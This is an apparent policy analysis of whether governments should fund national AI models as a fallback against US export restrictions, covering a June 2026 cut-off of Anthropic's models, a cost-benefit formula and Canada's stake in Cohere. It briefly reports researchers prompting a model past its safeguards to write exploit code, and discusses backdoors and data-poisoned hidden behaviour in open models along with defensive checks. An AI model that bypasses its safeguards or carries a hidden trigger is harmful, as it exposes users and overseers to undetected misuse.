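The same happens with skills unrelated to conflict. In Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. At that average pace, a seven-month lag amounts to about 36 percentage points, enough to separate a useful assistant from a useless one. Once the leaders get close to 100 per cent, the followers catch up and the lag stops mattering for that task.

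Frontier models are still better at long, unsupervised work. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as the best American models on rewriting whole programs. A company that wants to hand over such a job entirely would notice this gap, but one that has a programmer check each step would notice it much less.

Follower models are already good enough for many everyday jobs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and multi-step office tasks that pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Followers can also be much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28.

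Routine work such as translation and record-keeping has a fixed standard, and once a model meets it, a better one adds little. A national model a year and a half behind the frontier could do much of this work, but so could a free model six months behind.

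## How reliable foreign models and chips are as a supply

The value of a fallback model depends on how often foreign models become unavailable, for how long, and to whom. Before June 2026, people arguing about this mostly had to guess what the US government might do, but now there is a short record to draw on.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Financial Times named Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that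 set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers and ruled out compulsory licensing.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older ones running.

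The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, though the company had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. Lutnick's stated reason for the export controls was that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might misuse the models, according to a copy of the letter obtained by Reuters and cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

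G7 leaders met at Evian in France three days later. Chan's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way there that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron looked for a way round the ban, talking to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about supplying the best models through "trusted partners". The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, praised the United States for making companies release powerful models responsibly, and said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best ones. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) adds that the trusted partners could be countries or companies.

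Companies took positions that matched what they sell. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, warned that Europe risked "total irrelevance" without its own technology (AFP, *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported it, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026).

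Access came back in stages, with American users first. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic described them as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of the public. The Next Web (2026) reports that the US government had approved each partner. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the launch at the government's request and doesn't want this to become the default.

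The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when it could give Glasswing's foreign partners access to Mythos 5. OpenAI got permission for a general launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

### How the order worked in law

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department doesn't publish these letters. It has regularly used them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it often follows them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

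The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

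The department had to interpret both broadly to cover Anthropic. For the first time, it treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. And it applied a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to all foreigners.

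An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its powers. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department clear authority over remote access, which suggests that it may have lacked that authority in June. These legal doubts do little to protect a foreign buyer, because Anthropic obeyed on the day the letter arrived and a lawsuit takes months. No contract with a foreign government would have allowed Anthropic to ignore the order.

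### What has changed since

The US government finished its voluntary framework for new frontier models in early August but has not published it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies will treat the government's requests as orders after what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is left-leaning and often at odds with the president, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June. The White House disputes it. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that an official said the administration does not approve releases, while two other people said it now chooses who gets the newest models.

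A "trusted partner" programme gives companies access to models before the public. The Information reported in September that outsiders don't know how to qualify (*Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*). Without access to the rules, a hospital trust in Lyon or Toronto can't plan around them.

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. In late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving the institute new models before launch, arguing that American companies' models should be tested first in the United States. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course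 on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Few allies can offer American developers as much technical help as Britain, yet its access was still restricted for about two weeks.

In November the United States and a group of partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica and set up five working groups to protect sensitive technologies, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. The purpose is to reduce risks from China. The reported terms don't give the signatories any right to American models.

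### Restriction by degrees

Since July the disputes have been about who gets a model first, and on what terms. *Against Comparative Advantage* anticipated this, comparing AI with the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States supplies to allies at different levels according to their alignment and investment. Developers already vary how much text each customer can process and how quickly. The past six months offer examples of most kinds of restriction:

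| Restriction | Example from 2026 | What the user still has |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 for 18 days | Older models and other suppliers |
| Approval by name | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners | The previous model, for 12 more days |
| Loss of early access | Anthropic limits British testing of Mythos 5.1 | The model after its release |
| Rationing | Subscribers can spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 in its first week back | The best model for part of the work |
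| Substitution | Fable 5's safeguards pass blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 | A weaker answer |
| New conditions | Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days | The model, with less privacy |

Anthropic also applied the last three controls to Americans, for reasons of safety or capacity. They matter to foreign governments because they could be applied differently to different countries. The new safeguards on Fable 5 also flag more harmless requests during routine programming, and an agency whose requests are often answered by Opus 4.8 instead has lost part of what it paid for. The data rule is awkward for a foreign ministry because the CLOUD Act would cover any data Anthropic keeps.

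A cut-off is easy to recognise, and a minister can order everyone onto the fallback the same day, but slower service and weaker answers are harder to recognise. They also seldom justify a national model. A 12-day wait for GPT-5.6 is far shorter than the 16 to 20 months by which a national project with a $10 million training run might trail the frontier. Gradual restriction would have to become severe and lasting before officials were better off with the domestic model, and by then they could probably switch to another supplier or an open-weight model.

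### Weights already downloaded

An order to Anthropic could not have stopped a model running on a French or Australian government's own servers. A developer can stop publishing new weights, but nobody can withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. Users would then have months to find a replacement as their copies became outdated, whereas Fable 5's users had no notice.

This permanence is also a reason the supply of new open-weight models may end. Anthropic dealt with the Amazon finding by training a new filter and running it on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model can't add a filter to copies that other people run. As models get better at hacking, developers and governments will have a stronger safety case against publishing them.

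Open models could also fall further behind for commercial reasons. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that leading companies learn from how customers use their products and can buy the best training exercises under exclusive contracts. Open-weight developers have less usage data to learn from and less access to the best exercises.

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, which raises two worries. One is political bias, since these models may reflect the Communist Party's views. Testers can find much of this bias by asking about Taiwan or Tiananmen, and further training may reduce it. The other is a backdoor, which ordinary testing is unlikely to find because testers don't know what triggers it.

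Running a Chinese model on computers with no internet connection keeps the data in the country, but a backdoored model could still write insecure code or overlook a particular piece of malicious software. Officials can reduce this risk by having a second model from another country check the output and by requiring human approval before the model acts. These precautions are more than enough for translating school letters, but they may not be enough for defence work, where a model with a known history has the clearest advantage.

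A national model doesn't necessarily have a known training history. Someone can plant hidden behaviour in a model through its training data, so a team that distils a Chinese model or trains on unvetted web text could reproduce that behaviour in its own model. The advantage comes from knowing and checking what went into the model, an expense many national projects have not budgeted for.

### Chips and cloud

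A state that trains its own model no longer depends on a foreign developer, but it usually still depends on American chips. The law protects chip buyers less than model buyers. The Commerce Department had to stretch its powers to cover access to Fable 5, but it has controlled chip exports for years using the same kind of letter. The current administration has mostly loosened controls on allies, but it could tighten them again just as quickly. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, a broad set of Biden-era AI export controls.

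Unlike a subscription, chips that are already installed keep working if the supplier stops selling. The $10 million training run in the earlier example takes about 4.5 million chip-hours. At the ratios reported for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, all the R&D compute around such a run would come to 20–47 million chip-hours. A government that already owned 5,000 H100s could do the whole project in 5 to 13 months without buying more, if it did not also need those chips to answer users' requests.

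An export ban would therefore do little immediate harm to a modest fallback, though its chips would wear out and the models trained on them would fall further behind. The ban would end a frontier project that still had to buy most of Leicht's 3 million chips.

Rented computers are a less secure supply. If using a model over the internet counts as an export, the department could make the same argument about using chips over the internet, and the bill before Congress would strengthen its position. Customers who bought Fable 5 through a cloud company also lost access in June, and Anthropic had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services after the controls ended. A government that trains on an American cloud should at least keep a current copy of the weights at home, along with enough of its own chips to run them.

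### Whether leverage would help

Some middle powers control things the American AI industry needs, such as ASML's chipmaking machines, and could in theory withhold them if the United States cut off its models or chips. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that the United States could respond with harsher measures in the same field or retaliate in others, such as trade or defence.

A simpler objection is that leverage can deter only officials who consider the other side's response before they act. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all matter to the chip industry, but the June order covered their citizens like everyone else's. Leicht believes that American officials acted for domestic reasons, chose export controls because they were quick, and gave no serious thought to allies.

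It would also work too slowly to end a short interruption. Fable 5's users lost access in an evening, while a missing machine would reduce a chip factory's output only months or years later. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, followed by everyone who buys chips, including governments with national models.

Leverage is better suited to negotiating long-term commitments, such as equal access to new models. Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect leverage to be most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. But a state with such leverage can use it to secure foreign models as well as chips, so having it is not in itself a reason to build a national model.

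### Why long cut-offs may be unlikely

American companies want foreign customers, and the US government wants allies to use American rather than Chinese technology. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, warns that the restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers. The record so far is consistent with these incentives to keep supplying foreign customers. The government reversed the order on Fable 5 after 18 days, the limit on GPT-5.6 after 12, and the request about British testing after roughly two weeks.

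Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the June order was hard to sustain because users could find similar capabilities elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support this argument, since every model it tried could reproduce the exploit at issue. This is reassuring for most public services, which could have made do with an older model or a competitor's.

The argument is weaker for a model that has no equivalent. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and American organisations regained access to it before foreign ones did. If a future model is far ahead of its rivals, the United States will lose fewer sales by withholding it and have more reason to do so. Carnegie calls this situation Chokepoint World.

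In return for the quick reversals, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. This makes another emergency order less likely, because officials should find problems before release, but it also gives them more time to decide who else may have the model. Foreign buyers will probably face long waits for the most powerful systems more often than sudden losses of access.

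Three short episodes under one administration can't show how the United States would treat an ally during a serious quarrel. The restrictions so far all arose from worries about security or disputes over who should test American models, and none was meant to punish a particular country. The companies have much the same commercial interest in every rich ally, but allies' political relations with the United States vary and can change quickly. Leicht cites Canada, whose relationship with Washington deteriorated faster than most people had expected.

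## A worked calculation of when building pays

A fallback model is a form of insurance, so a government can compare its yearly cost with the loss it would prevent in an average year. Building pays if:

p × L × (e_n − e_o) + B > C

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Yearly chance of losing access to foreign AI models |
| L | Cost of a full year without them, if the country had no substitute |
| e_o | Share of that loss the country would avoid by using open-weight models |
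| e_n | Share it would avoid if it also had a national model |
| B | Other yearly benefits, such as skills, bargaining power and better service in national languages |
| C | Yearly cost of developing the national model |

A government that builds its own model can still download free ones, so e_n is never lower than e_o. The difference between them is what the national model adds. If the free models are at least as good and the government trusts them with all its work, that difference is zero and only B can justify the cost. C excludes the computers that run the model during a cut-off, because an open-weight fallback needs the same ones.

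Cut-offs can last less than a year, so p is the expected share of a year without foreign models. A p of 5 per cent could mean a year-long cut-off once every 20 years, or an 18-day one every year. Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, but they still had older models and other suppliers, so they lost much less than 18 days' worth of L.

*Sovereign AI* (2025) sets out a related model for developing economies such as India, in which a planner divides a limited budget among several kinds of AI capacity. In that setting, spending on AI models achieves little if the country's data or computing lags behind. The same caution applies to e_n, since a government can spend all of C and still get a poor AI model.

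### What losing foreign AI would cost

L is hard to estimate, because most estimates cover the value of all AI to the United States. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up every AI tool for a month for a payment of between $1 and $500. The mean amount required was $124.50, and the median was about $11. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, a little under 0.6 per cent of American output.

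The answers were hypothetical, and the true average could be higher because 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. People who used several tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one, which may mean that one tool can easily replace another. If so, losing one supplier would cost far less than losing them all.

Much of this value never appears in GDP. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on productivity growth still looks small and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. An L of 1 per cent of output is therefore probably too high for 2026.

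Forecasts for later years are much larger. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic working paper, estimates that American output in 2030 will be 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 per cent higher than it would be without AI in its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, but gives no probabilities for them. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

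These differences come from the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that put different assumptions into the same formula. Acemoglu's result is slightly below the modest scenario, and Aghion and Bunel's is close to the substantial one. In a forecast quoted by Cunningham (2025), if AI makes office and professional workers 30 per cent more productive, and they earn about 60 per cent of all wages, output rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent, over ten years.

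None of these figures measures L exactly. A country that lost foreign models would keep some of AI's benefits, which makes L smaller. But if firms had reorganised around the technology and lost it suddenly, L could exceed the original gain. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop mid-task in June. One per cent is a reasonable assumption for L over the next few years, but the result needs testing against much lower and much higher values.

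### A fallback for a two-trillion-dollar economy

Consider a country with an output of $2 trillion, somewhat smaller than Canada's. All the inputs here are assumptions. L is 1 per cent of output, or $20 billion, and p is 5 per cent. The government would trust open-weight models with 60 per cent of the work at risk. On the other 40 per cent, a national model would prevent half the loss, so e_n − e_o is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The expected benefit, before counting B, is:

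0.05 × $20 billion × 0.2 = $200 million a year

Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, so a project on that scale would almost break even. But Denain and Wu note that this figure covers only fees for outside computing services, not equipment the company owned. Staff would add about $144 million at Z.ai's rate of pay, raising C to $360 million. To break even, the project would then need a B of $160 million or a p of 9 per cent.

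A project built around a $10 million training run, which would cost roughly $60–115 million including staff, passes the test if it achieves the same difference of 0.2. Its model would probably be well over a year behind the frontier and worse than free models at most tasks, so almost all its value would have to come from work that the government won't give to a foreign open-weight model.

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

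| Assumption changed | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $200 million |
| p is 1% | $40 million |
| p is 20% | $800 million |
| L is 0.5% of output | $100 million |
| L is 1.6% (modest scenario) | $320 million |
| L is 8.3% (substantial scenario) | $1.66 billion |
| Government trusts open weights with 90% of the work | $50 million |
| Government trusts open weights with 20% of the work | $400 million |
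| B is $50 million | $250 million |

The evidence can't settle whether p is 1 per cent or 5 per cent, because the United States has never cut an ally off from all American models. For a small project, that difference alone is enough to determine whether building pays.

Trust is easier for a government to influence. With these inputs, the national model's yearly value falls by $50 million for every extra ten percentage points of work that officials are willing to give to open-weight models. Better checks on those models could therefore provide some of the same benefit for less money. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) recommends supporting open-source development to reduce dependence on foreign companies, which amounts to spending public money on raising e_o instead of e_n.

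A government that has never run an open model would be unprepared for a cut-off and would avoid very little of the loss in the first weeks, however capable the models are. Carollo and colleagues cite a poll in which fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who use AI use open models.

B is easy to exaggerate. If the country spent $2 billion a year on foreign AI and got a 2.5 per cent discount by having its own model, B would be $50 million a year. Better performance in a national language counts towards B only if the government could not get it by adapting an open-weight model.

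B can also be negative. Computer Weekly reports an Oxford Economics estimate that the strictest sovereignty rules would delay companies' adoption of AI by three to five years and cost Japan more than $58.2 billion by 2035. Spread over ten years and scaled to an economy half the size of Japan's, that is about $2.9 billion a year, over ten times the benefit of the fallback. A government can avoid most of this loss by building a model without forcing anyone to use it. Oxford Economics says that sovereignty policies need not reduce productivity if they keep the market open.

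### Cheaper training on both sides

Cheaper training lowers C but also raises e_o, because free models improve too. It may even raise the government's trust in free models, since a larger number of friendly countries will be able to release their own, as Switzerland has with Apertus.

In the example, p × L is $1 billion, so each hundredth of the difference between e_n and e_o is worth $10 million a year. Suppose the $216 million computing bill halves to $108 million. To cover that bill, the national model now has to prevent 10.8 percentage points more of the loss than free models do, down from 21.6. But if better free models cut the difference from 0.2 to 0.05, the benefit falls to $50 million. The project would then fall short of breaking even by $58 million a year, compared with $16 million before. Staff costs make the shortfall larger.

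Cheaper training therefore strengthens the case for building only if the yearly saving is larger than the fall in the model's yearly benefit. The case would be strongest if methods kept improving while companies stopped publishing their weights, a future that *Against Comparative Advantage* considers likely. A government that agrees should use a lower e_o for later years, but not for this one, because it can already download strong models.

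### When the dangers arrive together

The calculation so far uses a single average for each input, which can mislead if the inputs are correlated. The United States has more reason to restrict very powerful models, and losing access to those models would also cost the most.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of a calm world, in which p is 2.5 per cent and L is 0.5 per cent of output, and a 20 per cent chance of a dangerous one, in which p is 15 per cent and L is 3 per cent. The averages of p and L are still 5 per cent and 1 per cent. With a difference of 0.2 in both worlds, the fallback is worth $50 million a year in the calm world and $1.8 billion in the dangerous one. The expected value is 0.8 × $50 million + 0.2 × $1.8 billion = $400 million a year, twice the earlier result.

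That would cover Z.ai's computing and staff. But Leicht's objection to follower models implies a much smaller difference in the dangerous world. If the difference is only 0.02, the expected value drops to $76 million. Much of the dispute over fallback models is therefore about how well a model behind the frontier would work in the worst case. A difference of 0.2 may be about right for routine services, but it is too high for contests between rival cyber forces.

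### The joint frontier project

Leicht's joint project would cost about $125 billion a year. If its members had a combined output of $25 trillion, roughly that of the EU, Canada and Australia, the project would take 0.5 per cent of it. The fallback on Z.ai's scale costs about 0.01 per cent of output for computing alone, or 0.02 per cent with staff.

A frontier model should prevent more of the loss than a fallback, so suppose that e_n − e_o is 0.5. Ignoring B, the project breaks even when p equals 1 per cent divided by L:

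| Loss from a year without foreign models | Yearly chance of cut-off needed |
|---|---|
| 1% of output | 100% |
| 1.6% (modest scenario) | 63% |
| 8.3% (substantial scenario) | 12% |
| 32.4% (extreme scenario) | 3% |

With a loss of 1 per cent, the project pays only if a cut-off is certain. With a loss of 8.3 per cent, it begins to look like a reasonable bet if everything works. But Leicht expects the project to take about two years to reach the frontier, so the first four years of spending would provide only two years of protection. That doubles the required chance of a cut-off to 24 per cent in the substantial scenario. If the project had only an even chance of reaching the frontier, and was worth nothing otherwise, it would double again to 48 per cent.

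The members would also own a company that might be very valuable. If they could sell it for $250 billion after four years, they would recover half the cost, and every figure in the table would halve. Leicht compares this stake to a "volatile, overconcentrated sovereign wealth fund". Owning it is a poor reason to start the project but a benefit if the project succeeds. The project makes sense only for governments that expect both that AI will transform their economies within a few years and that the United States will withhold it.

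### Option value and learning

A yearly sum also leaves out the value of being able to build later. Suppose the world is calm today but has a one-in-five chance of becoming dangerous in three years. Building on Z.ai's scale now would cost about $1.1 billion over the three calm years and return $150 million. Keeping a small team that trains test models might cost $20 million a year, or $60 million in all.

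If the world did become dangerous, a fallback would be worth $1.8 billion a year and cost $360 million, a net gain of $1.44 billion. A team that could deliver it one year sooner would have an expected value of 0.2 × $1.44 billion = $288 million, almost five times the team's cost. This result depends on the fallback being useful in the dangerous world. With Leicht's pessimistic difference of 0.02, the government would never build the fallback, and the team would be worth nothing as preparation.

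Lu and colleagues, who favour small early projects of this kind, also suggest that governments agree in advance on what would reopen the decision, such as a big improvement in open models, a change in a supplier's prices or policies, or clear growth in domestic expertise. That would help them avoid building in a panic after a cut-off or continuing to fund a project that free models have overtaken.

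Learning also lowers later costs. Lu and colleagues say that well-designed training software, which a government can't easily buy for very large models, can double a team's efficiency. If it did so here, the second year's computing would cost about $108 million instead of $216 million. That saving belongs in a calculation covering several years, and it disappears if the government disbands the team after one model.

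Winter-Levy and his colleagues warn that countries that wait for complete certainty may act too late, and cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But that investment, like POSCO, is a single success picked with hindsight.

### Deterrence and security

A fallback might also make a cut-off less likely. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that even minimal fallback capacity can make withdrawal damaging to the supplier instead of catastrophic for the buyer. The extra benefit is the fall in p × L × (1 − e_n). If e_n is 0.65 and the fallback cuts p from 5 to 4 per cent, it saves another 0.01 × $20 billion × 0.35 = $70 million a year. This deterrence would save nothing against an order like the one in June, which American officials issued for domestic reasons.

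Security is the hardest benefit to value in dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a country without frontier models would lose cyber defences as well as productivity, while its attackers might still have such models. In 2022 a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica's government to declare a national emergency, and lost output is a poor measure of the harm such an attack does to a state. One crude way to allow for this is to count each dollar lost in a crisis as two. The basic $200 million benefit then becomes $400 million, enough to cover Z.ai's computing and staff costs.

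Governments have paid for this sort of insurance before. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, despite its alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the parallel with AI close. It is weaker in one respect, because Europe could not download a free copy of GPS, so e_o in the formula was near zero. For many uses of AI, e_o is already well above that.

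## Canada and France: state support for private developers

Unlike Galileo, which European governments own, Cohere and Mistral are private companies. Canada and France have put public money into them in the hope of having a domestic AI supplier without running one. Private investors carry most of the cost, but they also own most of each company, which leaves the government with fewer ways to make it serve a national purpose.

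### How Canada came to own part of Cohere

Cohere, a seven-year-old Toronto company, sells AI systems that businesses and governments can run on their own computers. Federal support began in December 2024, when the government offered Cohere up to C$240 million for computing, the first award under its C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy (Department of Finance Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). The strategy also pays for public supercomputers and a fund that helps companies get computing time. Chatham House describes the strategy as a response to high costs and limited domestic capacity. The government finalised the award in March 2025, and it covers a third of a C$725 million Cohere project that would use a new data centre in Canada (Government of Canada, 2025).

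In August 2025 the Canadian government and Cohere signed a memorandum on using the company's technology in the civil service (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). That autumn the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, went further, saying, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion." Scott (2026), in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, treats her remark as the start of a policy of taking stakes in promising AI firms.

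Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the stake in Cohere on 29 October 2026, while hosting EU leaders in Montreal. The government will buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares, or about US$1.14 billion at the exchange rate in Chang's *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (2026). Scott thinks it is probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a private technology company.

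The purchase is part of a funding round that aims to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (McIntyre, 2026, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*). The full C$1.6 billion will buy about 4.5 per cent of the company if that valuation includes the new money, or about 3.7 per cent if it doesn't. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, is leading the round, and the other investors include Nvidia, Bell Ventures and Inovia Capital.

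In return, Cohere has promised to keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). It has also promised that by 2030 it will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing there. It will pay for research partnerships and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress.

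The computing promise is worth about as much as the government's whole investment. At Leicht's price of $92,000 to $100,000 per installed chip, C$1.7 billion would buy roughly 12,000 to 13,000 chips. Those chips could complete the $10 million training run from the earlier example, and all the experiments around it, in two to six months. Cohere will therefore have more than enough computing in Canada for a modest fallback model, although it will also need those chips to serve customers.

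### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere announced in April 2026 that it would combine with Aleph Alpha, a German developer that works mainly for governments and regulated industries. The companies signed a merger agreement on 16 September, but the deal still needs regulatory approval. Cohere plans to have more than 1,000 employees, headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and a research centre in Heidelberg. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, will become chief operating officer.

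Carney said that Cohere would stay Canadian, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026). That promise allows for a second headquarters in Berlin, so it does not determine where the company will put its best researchers or its next large training cluster. Schwarz Group, already a major investor in Aleph Alpha, is now also leading Cohere's funding round.

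The merger is also a small version of the pooling that Leicht and others recommend. Canada and Germany launched a technology alliance in February 2026, and in June a reporter asked Carney whether it was meant to offer an alternative to American big tech. "'Yes' is the short answer," he replied, according to CFJC Today. Both governments want a domestic supplier, and they could now share the cost of one. But if the United States restricted access to its models, both would want the same engineers and chips at the same time, and no published document specifies which country would get priority.

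### What Cohere's models can do

The announcement of the stake included no benchmark scores. The government said that the money would let Cohere develop "far more advanced models and products", which suggests that the company is not yet near the frontier. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, calls it the largest AI company outside the United States and China. By valuation, that is narrowly true, since Cohere is worth C$35.7 billion (about US$25 billion) and Mistral about US$24 billion.

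Spending gives a rough idea of how far Cohere is likely to trail the leading developers. Cohere plans to invest C$4 billion in research and infrastructure by the end of 2031, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026). Over five years that comes to about US$570 million a year, a seventh of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute alone in 2025. By the earlier calculation, a developer with a seventh of the leaders' computing power would trail them by about nine months. If Anthropic's budget has since grown to 3.5 times its 2025 level, Cohere's is one twenty-fifth as large, and the lag would be about fourteen months.

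This calculation is based on budgets rather than model tests, and Cohere could shorten the lag by distilling stronger models. But the best open-weight models are probably six to eight months behind the frontier on demanding work, and Cohere would have to spend unusually well to beat them at general tasks.

It may not need to, because alongside its Command language models Cohere sells tools for searching documents, translating text and transcribing speech, routine work in which a lag matters least. Its customers include the bank RBC and the submarine maker TKMS. In October 2026 it agreed to buy Aisle, a Czech start-up that uses AI for cyber security.

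Commercial results have been mixed. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* cites a report that Cohere's sales reached about US$100 million a year in 2025, US$350 million less than it had told investors in 2023 to expect by then. Cohere now counts 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year ago. Even if its sales have quadrupled since that report, investors value it at more than 60 times its yearly revenue. Mistral's investors value it at about 24 times the annual revenue it expects to have at the end of 2026.

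### The argument in Canada

Conservative MPs have led the criticism. Adam Chambers welcomed Cohere's growth but asked why the government had to be a shareholder. If the terms were good, he argued, Canada's large pension funds should have supplied the money. Leslyn Lewis, the party's AI critic, asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have, and what would happen if someone bought the company or it broke its promises.

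The government has not answered most of these questions. The Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state company that negotiated the purchase, declined to tell McIntyre what terms it had agreed to. Venture capitalists told BetaKit that they also wanted to know which milestones Cohere must meet and what control the government would get. Some policy specialists object in principle to ministers choosing which companies to support.

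The government defends the stake as an ordinary investment. Carney said it was buying on a "commercial basis" alongside private investors (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*) and that Canadians would share in the company's success. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, has said it won't be the last such stake.

Private money in the same round is some protection against overpaying. But two of the main investors have other reasons to take part. Nvidia sells the chips that Cohere will need, and Schwarz Group gains if the merger with Aleph Alpha succeeds. Their willingness to pay this price is therefore weaker evidence that it is fair than a pension fund's would be.

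Chambers's question also matters for Cohere's value as a fallback. In the worked example, a fallback for a $2 trillion economy was worth $200 million a year. Canada's commitment comes to about US$285 million a year over the four years to 2030, but the government is buying shares, so it should get some of that back. If it eventually sold them for half what it paid, the cost would fall to about US$140 million a year, and the purchase would look worthwhile.

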